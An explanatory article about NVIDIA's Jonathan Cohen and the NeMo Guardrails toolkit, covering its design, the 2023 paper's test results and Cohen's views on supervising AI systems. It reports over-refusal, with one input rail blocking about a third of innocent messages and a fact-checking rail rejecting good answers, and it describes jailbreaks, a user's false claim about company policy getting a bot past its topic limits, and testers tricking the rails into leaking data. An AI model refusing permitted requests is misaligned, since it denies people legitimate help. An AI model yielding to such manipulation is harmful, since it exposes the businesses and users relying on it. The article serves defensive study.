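# Jonathan Cohen, NeMo Guardrails and NVIDIA's safety tools for language models

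## Who is Jonathan Cohen, and why did NVIDIA build NeMo Guardrails?

Jonathan Cohen is vice president of applied research at NVIDIA, the American company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do much of the computing behind modern AI. In AI safety he is known for his part in NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that NVIDIA released on 25 April 2023 to check and steer what a chatbot says while people are using it. Cohen presented the software to the press and later co-wrote a research paper about it. (The Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan D. Cohen is a different person.)

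NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the AI model. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can write its own rules, such as that the bot should discuss the company's products and avoid politics. The software checks messages before they reach the model and replies before they reach the user. Engineers call such a rule a guardrail, or a rail for short. In its technical post on the launch, NVIDIA compared these rules to the barriers along a highway, which mark the width of the road and stop cars from leaving it.

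### From film effects to language software

Cohen worked on visual effects technology for films before he moved into AI. He received a degree in mathematics and computer science from Brown University in 2000, according to *Jonathan Cohen*, a profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts. A speaker biography at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics credits him with work on films including *Spider-Man 3* and the first *Chronicles of Narnia*. At the studio Rhythm & Hues, he worked on fluid-dynamics tools that let artists animate liquids and gases realistically. The work earned him an Academy Award for technical achievement in 2007, which NVIDIA listed among its employees' honours in early 2019.

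When the speaker biography was written, before the film *Hancock* opened in July 2008, Cohen was already a research scientist at NVIDIA, working on physical simulation and parallel software. That work is fairly close to AI, since simulating smoke and training a neural network both require a great deal of arithmetic that a GPU can do in parallel. According to The Org, he also helped found NVIDIA's deep learning software group during this first period at the company.

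Cohen stayed at NVIDIA for eight years, spent the next three at Apple as a director of engineering, and then returned to NVIDIA to lead its software for speech and language, according to NVIDIA's *Jonathan Cohen*, an undated author page that still lists him as senior director for AI software. Counting from 2008, he returned around 2019. By April 2023 he was vice president of applied research. He still held that post when he gave a keynote at NVIDIA's AI Day in Seoul on 9 November 2026, according to *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* (Kwon, 2026).

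The language software he came back to lead includes NeMo, NVIDIA's collection of tools for building, adapting and running AI models. NeMo Guardrails is one of those tools.

### What a language model does, and how it goes wrong

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. An LLM answers a question by adding one fragment of text at a time, each picked from the likely continuations. LLMs can write essays, summarise contracts and produce working software this way. The same question can get different replies, and because nobody writes the answers in advance, a company cannot review everything its chatbot might say before opening it to the public.

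Language models generate likely text, which isn't necessarily true. Ordinary text generation doesn't include looking up claims, so a model asked for sources on an obscure subject can produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, with a credible author, title and journal. This is usually called hallucination. TechTarget's *Nvidia NeMo Guardrails addresses trust concerns with AI bots* gave invented books and invented academic authorities as examples. Such errors are hard to catch because they look like correct answers, and a customer has no particular reason to doubt them.

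The makers of LLMs try to shape their models' behaviour with further training, called alignment training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's replies, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. A model trained this way will usually decline to write malicious code or insult the user. The training makes some replies much less likely, but it does not add a rule that the model must obey or a line of code that a customer could edit.

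A jailbreak exploits this. It is a message written to make a model ignore its limits, perhaps by wrapping a forbidden request in a story or giving the model a character to play. An attacker who fails against a defence that works by probability can try again. There were many examples of jailbreaks in the months before the launch, and Gizmodo's *Nvidia Open Sources Universal ‘Guardrails’ to Keep Those Dumb AIs in Line* recounted some of them. Users had got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to produce a Nazi salute and other racist statements. Snapchat had opened its My AI chatbot to all its users the week before the launch, and one of them got it to produce a racial slur with a prompt that had failed when other people tried it.

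### Why a company wants limits of its own

Alignment training targets behavior that almost all of a model maker's customers would want to prevent, but much of what worries a particular business is specific to that business. The Decoder's *Guardrails for ChatGPT* gives the example of a support chatbot, which should not recommend a competitor's products or write an essay on free will. Neither reply would hurt anyone, and OpenAI has no reason to train its models against either. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) gives the example of a dentist's office bot, which should talk about the dentist's services and not the receptionist's salary.

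A company may also need to limit what its chatbot promises. In a later interview, Fiddler AI's *Inference, Guardrails, and Observability for LLMs with Jonathan Cohen*, Cohen recalled news stories about customers who had talked a company's chatbot into offering them a discount. Whether a discount is allowed depends on the company's policy at the time. The people who trained the model could not have known that policy, so the company needs a way to add the limit itself.

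By early 2023 developers were connecting LLMs to email, calendars and company databases, often through LangChain, a popular open-source toolkit for that purpose. These connections made chatbots riskier, because a cleverly worded message might cause an action as well as an embarrassing reply. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia sets up Guardrails to keep Generative AI on track* reported that Cohen raised this risk at the press briefing for the launch. He called the connections "a very attractive attack surface" and argued that anyone who lets a model act in the world should monitor the requests that reach it.

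NVIDIA had a commercial reason to address the risks of generative AI. On the day NeMo Guardrails launched, Kahn (2023), in *Executives know the generative A.I. boom is a big deal*, discussed it alongside a new survey by the accounting firm KPMG of 225 executives at American companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Ninety percent had "moderate to highly significant" concerns about the risks of generative AI and doubts about how to reduce them, and 6% thought their company had a mature programme for governing it. Sixty percent were probably two years away from putting their first system to use. Kahn thought worry about risk was slowing adoption, which might in turn slow sales of NVIDIA's chips.

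The KPMG survey supports only part of that reading. The executives named cost and the lack of a clear business case as their biggest obstacles. Guardrails don't reduce cost and, as Cohen told Kahn, can increase it.

### The launch of April 2023

Cohen told TechCrunch, in a statement Gizmodo relayed, that NVIDIA had been working on NeMo Guardrails for years and had found about a year before the release that it would work well with OpenAI's GPT models. That would have been in the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT existed. The guardrails may well have begun as a way to script conversations and only later become a safety tool, though Cohen did not spell out that history at the launch. NVIDIA's technical post likened using the software to using a traditional dialog manager, a program that keeps an automated assistant to a planned course of conversation, and Cohen had returned to NVIDIA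 to lead its work on conversation software.

In his own announcement, Cohen, in *Right on Track*, divided the boundaries that a developer could set into three kinds:

- Topical guardrails keep the conversation on the subjects the company has chosen. Cohen's example was a customer-service assistant that does not answer questions about the weather.
- Safety guardrails are there to keep replies accurate and appropriate. One such rail checks facts against a company's store of documents and has the bot admit that it does not know, where it might otherwise have made something up.
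- Security guardrails restrict the outside software that the model can reach. A company can draw up an "allow list" of approved connections, and the model can then use those and no others.

The three categories of guardrail overlapped from the start. SiliconANGLE classed protection against jailbreaks as security, while NVIDIA's technical post classed attempts to trick a bot into inappropriate answers as safety. One of NVIDIA's examples of a topical guardrail, reported by Kahn, was about confidentiality, with a human-resources chatbot refusing to tell employees how many of their colleagues had taken parental leave. Because a single rail can serve more than one purpose, the three names are better read as a list of what companies feared than as a guide to how the software works.

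Other companies were working on the same problems in different ways. AIwire's *Nvidia’s AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations* reported that Microsoft had limited the number of questions a user could ask Bing, because long conversations tended to go astray. It also reported that OpenAI was working on the model itself and said GPT-4 gave 40% more accurate answers than its predecessor. The article quoted Kathleen Fisher, a director at the American defence research agency DARPA, who had suggested at an NVIDIA conference the month before adding "belts and suspenders" on top of the models to catch problems and make them rarer. NeMo Guardrails takes this approach. It leaves the model unchanged, and NVIDIA presented it as a complement to RLHF.

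NeMo Guardrails gave developers control that the model makers' own efforts did not. Developers write the rules in Colang, a language NVIDIA devised for describing conversations, and can add a new rule in a few lines. Cohen told AIwire that NVIDIA had made the system programmable "precisely so that you have total control over what this logic is". Developers do control the rules, but they don't fully control the results, because the software relies on a language model to interpret each message. A developer can decide what the software should do when a customer asks about a competitor, but the model must first recognise that the customer has done so.

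NVIDIA also gave the software away. It works with other companies' models, including ChatGPT, and its rule engine runs on ordinary processors, so developers don't need an NVIDIA chip to use it. Cohen's stated reason was that AI safety is a problem "the community needs to work on together". Gizmodo's reporter was more skeptical and pointed out that the guardrails would help promote NVIDIA's paid software for businesses. The two motives are compatible, because NVIDIA sells the hardware chatbots run on and benefits if a free tool makes companies less nervous about using them, whichever model they choose.

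### What Cohen conceded

Cohen's claims for the software varied with the setting. He told SiliconANGLE of language models that "it's difficult to use them if you're afraid of what they might say", and added, "The guardrails system solves that problem." He was much more careful at the press briefing, where, according to Fierce Sensors, he told reporters, "We don't think that we've solved any one of these problems." The aim was to gather the best current techniques in one place and replace them as better ones appeared. His announcement also called building good guardrails "a hard problem that will require lots of ongoing research".

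Cohen should be held to the careful version, since the first could be true even if the product reduced only fear. Outside analysts praised the product in similar terms. Karl Freund of the firm Cambrian AI told TechTarget that it would "lower the anxiety level" at companies that did not trust chatbots enough to use them. Lower anxiety is a benefit only to the extent that the guardrails work, because a company that deploys a chatbot in the mistaken belief that it is protected ends up worse off than one that waited.

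Cohen admitted to Kahn that some of the rails use additional language models to check the output of the main one and, depending on which rails a company chooses, can raise the cost of running the application. Each of these checks requires more computing, and the customer has to wait while it runs. Freund saw no way to avoid using one model to guard another: "You're not going to solve this problem by writing C code." A language model can often recognise a polite request for something forbidden, which a list of banned words would miss. But the checking model has the same tendency to make mistakes and be manipulated by a well-crafted message, so it can make failures rarer but can't rule them out.

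Buyers couldn't tell from the announcements how much the rails reduced bad replies. Neither Cohen's post nor NVIDIA's technical post included figures on how many bad replies the rails stopped, or how many harmless ones they stopped by mistake. Test results came in October, with the paper *NeMo Guardrails* (2023).

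## How does NeMo Guardrails work, and what did the 2023 tests show?

Traian Rebedea, Razvan Dinu, Makesh Sreedhar, Christopher Parisien and Jonathan Cohen of NVIDIA wrote the paper *NeMo Guardrails*. Rebedea and Dinu share the lead credit, and Cohen is listed last. The paper appeared in December 2023 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, among the demonstrations of working software, so most of it explains how the tool works. Its tests are small, and Cohen and his co-authors called the results "initial".

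### Embedded and programmable rails

The paper distinguishes embedded rails, which are limits trained into the model itself, from programmable rails, which a developer writes outside the model and applies while the application runs. RLHF produces embedded rails, and adding a new one takes a large set of replies that people have rated. A developer can write a programmable rail without such data, and can read it to see what it should do.

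The simplest programmable rail is an instruction that the software adds before the user's message to tell the model what to talk about. NVIDIA's *Topical Rails*, a tutorial about a fictional company's staff chatbot, includes an example of how this fails. With only general instructions, the bot refused to explain how to cook an apple pie. But when the user claimed that company policy allowed cooking in the kitchen and included two apple pie recipes, the bot offered to list both.

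For older customer-service bots, a designer listed every kind of request in advance and wrote every reply. The bot never said anything unexpected, but it couldn't handle a request the designer hadn't foreseen. NeMo Guardrails also uses planned conversations, but it adds an LLM to recognise what people mean and fill in whatever the developer didn't plan.

### One political question, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop doesn't want its chatbot to discuss politics. Its developer could write the following in Colang:

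```
define user ask about politics
  "Which party do you support?"
  "Is the government doing a good job?"

define bot inform cannot answer
  "I can only help with furniture and orders."

define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot inform cannot answer
```

The first block defines a canonical form, a short label for what a message means. The label here is "ask about politics", and the block gives two example messages. The second block defines a reply. The third defines a flow that links the two, so when a user asks about politics, the bot gives that reply.

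A customer now types, "Who should I vote for?" The question matches neither example, so the software has to work out that it belongs with them. As NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* explains, the software converts the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the five stored examples whose numbers are closest. Those examples and their labels go into a prompt, along with some general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. The LLM then writes a label for the new message, which should be "ask about politics". The developer's labels are only a guide, so the LLM can also make up a new one.

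Next the software determines what the bot should do. Here the label matches the politics flow, so the next step is "inform cannot answer" and the software doesn't need to call the LLM. If no flow matched, the software would give the LLM the most similar flows and have it generate the next step. In the paper's example, the developer of a travel bot has written a flow for booking bus tickets, and when a customer wants a flight, the model should generate a similar sequence.

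In the last step, the bot replies with a fixed sentence that the shop's developer wrote, word for word. If the developer hadn't written one, the LLM would write a reply to fit the label "inform cannot answer".

NeMo Guardrails can make one, two or three calls to the LLM for a message, and it makes fewer when the developer has planned for the request. In NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a greeting with a matching flow and ready-made replies took one call and 0.48 seconds. "What is the capital of France?", for which the developer had prepared nothing, took three calls and 1.79 seconds.

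James Briggs tried a rail of this sort in an August 2023 tutorial on NeMo Guardrails. Briggs gave a shopping assistant a few sample questions about politics, then asked what it thought of the president, in words that weren't among the samples. The bot gave its prepared reply, that it didn't like to talk about politics, and offered to help with shopping.

A rail like this is only as reliable as the LLM's labelling, because the flow itself is ordinary code that does the same thing every time once the label is right. If the LLM had labelled the voting question as a general one, the politics flow would not have started, and the model might well have answered. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on the search for similar examples, since a poor selection gives the LLM little guidance.

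In the apple pie tutorial, NVIDIA added a label for cooking, with two example questions about pasta, and a flow that refused such requests. The bot then refused the same message that had fooled it before. Developers have to write out a refusal if they want to control its exact words. The tutorial had no written refusal, so the LLM composed one, in which the bot agreed that the company allowed cooking in the kitchen.

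### Rails that check for harm and invention

Cohen and his co-authors call rails of this kind topical rails, which correspond to the topical category in Cohen's launch announcement. Their other main kind, execution rails, run Python code when a flow calls for it. Most of the launch's safety category consists of execution rails. Its security category, which concerned connections to outside software, can use both kinds. For example, one sample flow recognises a maths question and runs code that sends it to the calculation service WolframAlpha. The paper doesn't test whether the rails keep such connections safe.

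The toolkit came with three sorts of execution rail for safety. Each works by putting a yes-or-no question to an LLM.

The fact-checking rail is for bots that answer from a company's documents. The LLM receives the relevant passage and the bot's draft reply, and must decide from the passage alone whether it supports the reply. In the sample flow, an unsupported reply is removed and the bot says it doesn't know. The rail only tests whether the reply agrees with the document, so a reply that repeats an error in the document would pass.

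The hallucination rail is for the many questions that have no source document to check the answer against. The software asks the model the same question several times, at a higher randomness setting, and then has an LLM judge whether one of the answers agrees with the rest. Cohen and his co-authors took the idea from an earlier method called SelfCheckGPT. It works because a model's made-up answers tend to vary more between attempts than its factual ones, so the check would miss a mistake that the model repeats every time. In the sample flow, the bot still gives its answer but adds a warning that it may be wrong.

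Moderation rails check both the user's message and the model's reply. The input rail, also called the jailbreak rail, prompts an LLM to judge whether the message would lead a language model to break its moderation policies. The output rail prompts an LLM to judge whether the reply is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". A reply reaches the user only if both checks pass. Organisations will disagree about what counts as ethical, as the paper acknowledges, and developers can rewrite the prompt to fit their own standards.

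The checking LLM can err because it also only predicts a likely next word, in this case yes or no. It can mistake a harmless question about medicines for a dangerous one, or miss a dangerous request that appears in an innocent context. The software also pastes the user's message into the checking prompt, so any instructions in the message may influence the answer.

### Tests of the topical rails

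The tests mainly used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in late 2022, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. Both are long out of date, so the scores are best read as a record of what prompts could achieve with the models of 2023.

To test the topical rails, Cohen and his co-authors used a public collection of requests from bank customers, sorted into 77 intents, or kinds of request. They turned each intent into a canonical form and tested 231 messages, three for each. With all the remaining examples stored for comparison, text-davinci-003 labeled 77% of the messages correctly. Accuracy fell to 65% with three stored examples per intent and to 50% with one. NVIDIA's apple pie tutorial gives only one example for most of its forbidden topics, which keeps the tutorial short but would be a poor way to build a real bot.

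The same model got the next step right for 83% of the messages, so it must have done so even after some wrong labels. The labelling score also depended on how strictly the software matched labels. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 38% on exact matches because it tended to word labels in its own way. Its score rose to 73% when the software accepted the nearest label that the developer had defined.

With 231 messages, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about five points either way. That is precise enough to show that more examples help a great deal, but not to separate text-davinci-003 from Meta's open model Llama 2, which scored 76%. The furniture shop might do better than these scores, because sorting messages into 77 categories is harder than what it needs. It might do worse if its customers try to disguise what they want, which the bank's customers were not doing.

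### Tests of the moderation rails

The moderation test used 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts from collections published by the AI company Anthropic. The harmful prompts were among those that human raters had scored as most successful at getting bad replies out of a model.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
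| text-davinci-003, input rail | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | about 99% | 2% |

The rails raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 24% to 97% for text-davinci-003, which had little resistance of its own. The gain for gpt-3.5-turbo was much smaller, from 93% to 99%, or about six prompts, because its embedded rails already stopped most of the harmful ones. A sample of this size is large enough to establish the first gain, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often the rails fail. Three misses in 100 could reflect a true miss rate of anything from under 1% to more than 8%, and five blocked helpful prompts could reflect a rate of 2% or 11%.

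The wording of the checking prompt seems to matter too. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* records a version of the test, dated June 2023, that used a simpler prompt. In that version, text-davinci-003 blocked 80% of the harmful prompts and gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 70%. These numbers may not be directly comparable with the paper's. Since gpt-3.5-turbo refused 93% with no rails, the 70% probably counts only what the rails stopped.

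False alarms were the bigger problem. Half the prompts in the paper's test were harmful, but most messages to a company's chatbot are innocent, so even a modest false-alarm rate can block more innocent messages than harmful ones. In January 2024 NVIDIA tried a prompted input rail on ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 user messages of which about 7% were harmful. Running on a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with a more complex prompt, the rail caught 85% of the harmful messages. But only 16% of the messages it flagged were harmful, which means it blocked roughly a third of the innocent ones, a rate few companies could accept. NVIDIA described the rail as "overly defensive".

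### Tests of fact-checking and hallucination

To test fact-checking, Cohen and his co-authors took questions, passages and correct answers from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset, and had text-davinci-003 rewrite some of the answers into similar ones that the passage did not support. Both OpenAI models then judged about 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but an error rate of about 20% is high for a fact-checking rail.

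The rail missed some unsupported answers and rejected some supported ones. In a run that NVIDIA dated November 2023, with 100 supported and 100 unsupported answers, text-davinci-003 caught 93% of the unsupported answers but accepted only 70% of the supported ones. A bot with that rail would say "I don't know" in place of almost a third of its good answers. gpt-3.5-turbo caught 89% of the unsupported answers and accepted 76% of the supported ones. In the paper, gpt-3.5-turbo was better than text-davinci-003 at catching unsupported answers, the reverse of NVIDIA's later result. Gaps of four or six points between samples of 100 can easily arise by chance, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which model is better.

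The hallucination test was even smaller, with 20 questions based on false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. The only correct response was to point out the false premise or decline to answer. Without the rail, text-davinci-003 never did so, and the rail caught 70% of its made-up answers. On its own, gpt-3.5-turbo handled 65% of the questions correctly. With the rail, that rose to 95% according to the paper's main text, but the appendix gives a gain of 25%, which would make it 90%, and NVIDIA also recorded 90%. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the two figures differ by one question.

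A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 99%. A more serious problem is that every question was unanswerable, so a rail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The result supports the idea that comparing several answers can expose an invented one, but the test didn't measure how often the rail would flag a true answer.

### The limits the paper set out

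Using all three stages costs about three times as much as an ordinary reply and takes about three times as long. The software has to make the calls one after another because each uses the result of the one before. Safety checks add further cost and time. In the apple pie example, refusing the request took four calls, two of them moderation checks, and just over three seconds. When they wrote the paper, Cohen and his co-authors were looking into doing all three stages in a single call. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* includes this as an option, and it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On the banking messages, text-davinci-003 labelled 75% correctly with a single call, against 77% with the usual method.

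The paper says the approach "is not a perfect solution" and advises developers to avoid relying on the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety. It also advises them to test their rails thoroughly before putting an application in front of customers. The sample applications were meant as examples of how to build rails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features". The five authors also hoped to supplement the prompts with models built for some of these checks, and NVIDIA now supplies several.

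This caution was warranted, because the moderation test did not involve anyone trying to get past the rails. People had written its harmful prompts to provoke other models, before NeMo Guardrails existed. Outside testers who tried to break the example rails in 2023 found them unready for production. Cohen replied in the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (June 2023) that the software was a "starting point" for building chatbots that keep to a developer's guidelines. He said NVIDIA had released it so that the community could explore it, give feedback and contribute better techniques, and that the testers had "identified additional steps that would be needed to deploy a production application". NVIDIA had told the testers that it had fixed one of the root causes of the problems they found.

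Cohen's answer fits the advice he and his co-authors gave in the paper later that year. It fits less well with his launch-day remark that the guardrails system "solves that problem", which could have led a buyer to expect a finished product. He also told the Financial Times that NVIDIA had received no other reports of the software misbehaving, but declined to say how many businesses were using it. Without that number, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the rails held up, because hardly anyone may have put them to serious use yet.

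As a starting point, the toolkit also leaves most of the safety work to the customer. Dong and colleagues made this complaint in 2024 about NeMo Guardrails and two similar tools. They argued that all three gave developers basic infrastructure, such as a language for writing rules and a sample workflow, but that nobody had thoroughly studied whether developers could build a satisfactory guardrail with it. NVIDIA still warns on the project's page that the built-in rails "may or may not be suitable" for a given production use.

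## How does Cohen think companies should keep AI systems within bounds?

NeMo Guardrails may leave most of the safety work to the customer. Cohen described that work at length on 7 November 2024, on Fiddler AI's online interview series *AI Explained* (2024). His story about chatbots that customers had talked into a discount comes from the same conversation. The host was Krishna Gade, founder and chief executive of Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems and had connected that software to NeMo Guardrails. Both speakers had products to promote, and Gade rarely challenged Cohen.

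Cohen thinks a company should manage an AI system much as it manages its staff, by giving the system a definite job, teaching it the company's policies and monitoring its work.

### Starting with a narrow task

Cohen thinks most businesses have little use for an AI that will discuss anything. His example of a useful one was a system for checking expense claims, which doesn't need to discuss subjects like the French Revolution. The AI receives a receipt, an employee's claim and the company's reimbursement policy, and decides whether they match.

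To build such a system, a company first defines the task precisely. It then gathers examples, which it probably already has because its staff have been checking receipts for years. The company uses some to adapt a model and keeps the rest for testing, because a model can do well on the examples it trained on and still fail on new ones.

Cohen prefers this kind of test to a general ranking of chatbots. He mentioned Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers and vote for the ones they like. Voters tend to reward a friendly tone and a comfortable length, and Cohen wasn't sure that these qualities made a chatbot better. The ranking also doesn't measure how many bad receipts a model would approve for a finance department.

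People can't check every answer that a busy system gives, so companies often have another LLM grade them. In 2024, Cohen thought this was a good tradeoff because the grader, though probably less accurate than a person, could cover far more answers. He still regarded human judgement as the gold standard, but thought companies could train a model to judge a particular task better.

Cohen offered Amdocs, which makes software for telephone companies, as a success story about speed and cost. The company had stopped relying on several outside AI services and ran its models on its own infrastructure. As Cohen recalled, this cut delays by 80% with no loss of accuracy. The example supports his view that companies gain by choosing and adapting models for their own work, but he gave no figure for how often the systems strayed from that work.

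An LLM adapted to a narrow task, such as checking receipts, will usually keep much of what it learned before, quite possibly including facts about the French Revolution. By defining the task, the company can work out what to test and what to forbid, but it still has to enforce the limit.

Cohen also discussed adapting models in *What Open Source Teaches Us About Making AI Better*, an NVIDIA podcast episode from 24 September 2025. He and Bryan Catanzaro, NVIDIA's vice president of applied deep learning research, talked about Nemotron, the company's family of open AI models. NVIDIA publishes training data and methods along with the models. According to NVIDIA's transcript, Cohen said that a company whose policies ruled out some of the data could train its own version without it. A national project could add more material in its own language, and others could take only the parts they wanted,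 such as the software or a dataset.

This kind of control goes deeper than a guardrail because it changes what the model learns. It is also much more expensive, and few companies could afford to retrain a large model to remove some data. Even companies that know what data a model was trained on can't predict everything it will produce.

The argument that openness earns trust was mainly Catanzaro's, who said that people find a technology harder to trust if they don't know what is in it. Cohen's reasons were closer to engineering and business. NVIDIA can sell a faster chip, but he argued that it has to publish a more efficient training method for the rest of the world to benefit. NVIDIA's *Open Secret*, a company article promoting the episode, calls general and specialised intelligence both essential. That is compatible with Cohen's advice, since a company normally makes its specialised model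 by adapting a general one.

### Persuasion as a form of attack

Cohen told Gade that computer security used to be about APIs (application programming interfaces), the fixed sets of requests that one program can send to another. Attackers looked for ways to use an API that its developer hadn't intended, perhaps to get at private data. When a company puts a chatbot in front of an API, customers can make their requests in ordinary English, and the chatbot translates them. Attackers can now try to exploit the conversation itself, which Cohen called "the attack surface."

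Suppose a shop's chatbot can send requests to the shop's refund system. An attacker might once have looked for a malformed request that the refund system would wrongly accept. Now a customer can invent a story about a broken sofa, and if the chatbot treats the story as true, it will send a valid request for a refund the customer isn't due.

This is why Cohen sees security and dialogue design as overlapping, and why NVIDIA built its security checks on top of a system for modelling conversations. Ordinary software limits are still useful. If the refund system rejects any payment above £50 without a manager's approval, nothing a customer tells the chatbot will change that. Such a limit is more dependable than a conversational rail because it doesn't depend on interpreting what the customer meant. But it can't stop the bot from promising a larger refund, so the shop would want both.

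### A "fuzzy rules engine" that runs other people's checks

Gade compared NeMo Guardrails to a rules engine, a program that applies a company's if-then rules, and Cohen amended this to "a fuzzy rules engine". In one of his examples, a company could write a rule that politely ends the chat after a customer has been rude five times in a row without making a real request. The count is exact, but the software uses a model to judge which messages are rude, and that judgment is fuzzy.

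Cohen doesn't much mind whose detection models a company uses. He described the toolkit as an orchestrator that calls the detectors a company has chosen and acts on their results. He recommended using it with Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and said companies could also plug in their own detectors. He thought NVIDIA couldn't solve the whole problem of guardrails, just as it couldn't solve computer security, so it had designed the toolkit from the start to draw on other people's work. NVIDIA's product page still uses the word "orchestrating" and offers the company's own safety models alongside those of others.

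The design lets a company replace a weak detector without rewriting its rules. But false alarms add up across detectors. If a company runs five detectors that each wrongly stop 3% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop about 14% of those messages. The figure will be lower if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Either way, the company has to test the detectors together, because good scores on separate tests won't reveal the problem.

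Someone also has to watch the results. Cohen said NeMo Guardrails doesn't supply dashboards or look for unusual patterns, and he advised connecting it to a larger monitoring platform such as Fiddler's. He named Fiddler as a courtesy to his host, but the advice applies to any such product. Staff can also use the records to pick out good and bad replies and correct the bad ones, and the company can then retrain the model on the corrections.

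Those records may contain medical details or company secrets. NVIDIA's NIM packages a model as a container that customers run on their own machines. One of Cohen's arguments for it was that it lets a company decide where the data goes and whether to keep logs. A company that keeps no logs protects its users' privacy but loses much of the monitoring he recommends.

### The benefits chatbot

Cohen gave the example of a chatbot that NVIDIA was developing to answer employees' questions about benefits. An employee might ask which stock to buy with the money in a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. A human-resources officer isn't allowed to answer that question, so the chatbot shouldn't answer it either.

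Cohen would begin by giving the model guidelines or extra training so that it declines requests for investment advice. He would then add a guardrail to catch the ones it fails to decline. In NeMo Guardrails, this could work like the politics rail described earlier, with a label for these requests and a fixed refusal. Finally, he would monitor the bot to see how often it answers questions it shouldn't, and whether people have suddenly started to ask more of them. A sudden rise might only be a reaction to a fall in the stock market, or somebody might be testing the bot's limits.

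The company has to decide what counts as investment advice before it can do any of this, because no detector can decide that for it. "How much does the company contribute?" is a normal question about benefits. "Which fund has the lowest fees?" has a factual answer, but an employee could easily take that answer as a recommendation. "Which fund suits someone my age?" is a request for advice, though it doesn't mention stocks.

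Two defences help most when they fail on different questions. Suppose the model wrongly answers one forbidden question in ten, and the guardrail misses one in ten. If the failures are unrelated, only one forbidden question in a hundred gets an answer. But an employee who pretends to be asking for a friend may well get past both. If the two defences always fail together, the rate is still one in ten, the same as with one defence.

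Monitoring can show which of these is true if the monitor can catch failures that the guardrail misses. If the company uses the same detector for both jobs, a question that the detector doesn't recognise as investment advice will pass the guardrail and won't be counted as a failure, so the count will be misleadingly low. The company needs a different judge for monitoring, or people to read some of the conversations.

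Reading a random sample may not be enough. If 2% of questions ask for investment advice and the bot answers 1% of those, a sample of 1,000 questions will include about 20 requests for investment advice, and the bot will most likely have answered none of them. The company would learn more by writing several hundred difficult questions and testing the bot on them before employees ask similar ones.

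### Between a script and a free conversation

Cohen said there is always a trade-off between how easily a company can constrain an AI and how intelligent the AI is. Old, fully scripted customer-service bots are at one end. A developer who writes every line of such a bot can be completely confident that it will never say anything unwanted, but the bot will be fairly stupid, and customers often find these bots maddening.

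Companies want something between a dumb chatbot that is easy to control and one that understands far more of what people ask but is very hard to constrain. The second kind can do a customer's maths homework or deliver customer service as a sonnet. Cohen argued that if companies were content with the first kind, nobody would have bothered to invent LLMs.

A company can strike a different balance between these extremes for each subject. NeMo Guardrails can give a prewritten reply on one subject and let the model compose its own on another, so the benefits chatbot could explain the dental plan freely and still refuse investment advice in words that a lawyer has approved. The trade-off is therefore less severe than Cohen's two extremes suggest, although the refusal still depends on an LLM recognising the request.

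### Are AI systems as manageable as employees?

Gade asked who would be liable when an AI system did harm: the developer of the model, the company that deployed it or the supplier of the guardrails. Cohen replied by asking how companies think about responsibility for their employees. He said a company with both human and digital workers is responsible for the behaviour of both. He didn't say how much responsibility should fall on suppliers such as NVIDIA.

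He then used the same comparison to argue that companies will be able to control their AI systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most employees follow company policy most of the time.
2. They do so because companies train them and supervise their work.
3. Companies can train and supervise AI systems in similar ways.
4. These methods will work about as well on AI systems as they do on people.

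Cohen more or less stated the first three and left the fourth unspoken. He pointed out that chief executives don't lie awake worrying that their staff will ignore instructions. He concluded that managing employees is "not easy, but it's tractable", and saw no reason why managing AI should be less tractable.

Most employees do follow policy, and companies can use similar methods to supervise AI systems. NVIDIA's staff regularly retake a short course on its code of conduct, and call centres record conversations for supervisors to review. A company can likewise give an AI system written policies and extra training, and record everything it says. In some respects it can supervise the AI far more closely than it could a person. It can check every reply before the customer sees it, test the system on thousands of awkward conversations before launch, and correct every copy at once.

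The weakness in Cohen's argument is the claim that people behave because of training and supervision, which are only part of the reason. Employees also want to keep their jobs and stay out of court, and most of them arrive with a reasonable idea of right and wrong. A half-hour course on conduct works because they already know much of what it would otherwise have to cover. LLMs have absorbed much of this background from human writing, which supports Cohen's argument, but they apply it less reliably. For example, the office chatbot in NVIDIA's tutorial changed its answer about apple pie because a user claimed that company policy allowed cooking.

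People fall for such tricks too, and fraudsters regularly talk call-centre staff into resetting passwords. But a story that fools one employee may fail with the next, who may also report it. Copies of a chatbot are likely to share the same weakness, and an attacker can easily keep practising on them until something works.

AI systems could also go wrong together without an outside attacker. Later in the Fiddler AI interview, Cohen imagined one AI behaving oddly and interacting with others until a company had "a whole bunch of AI doing weird anomalous things".

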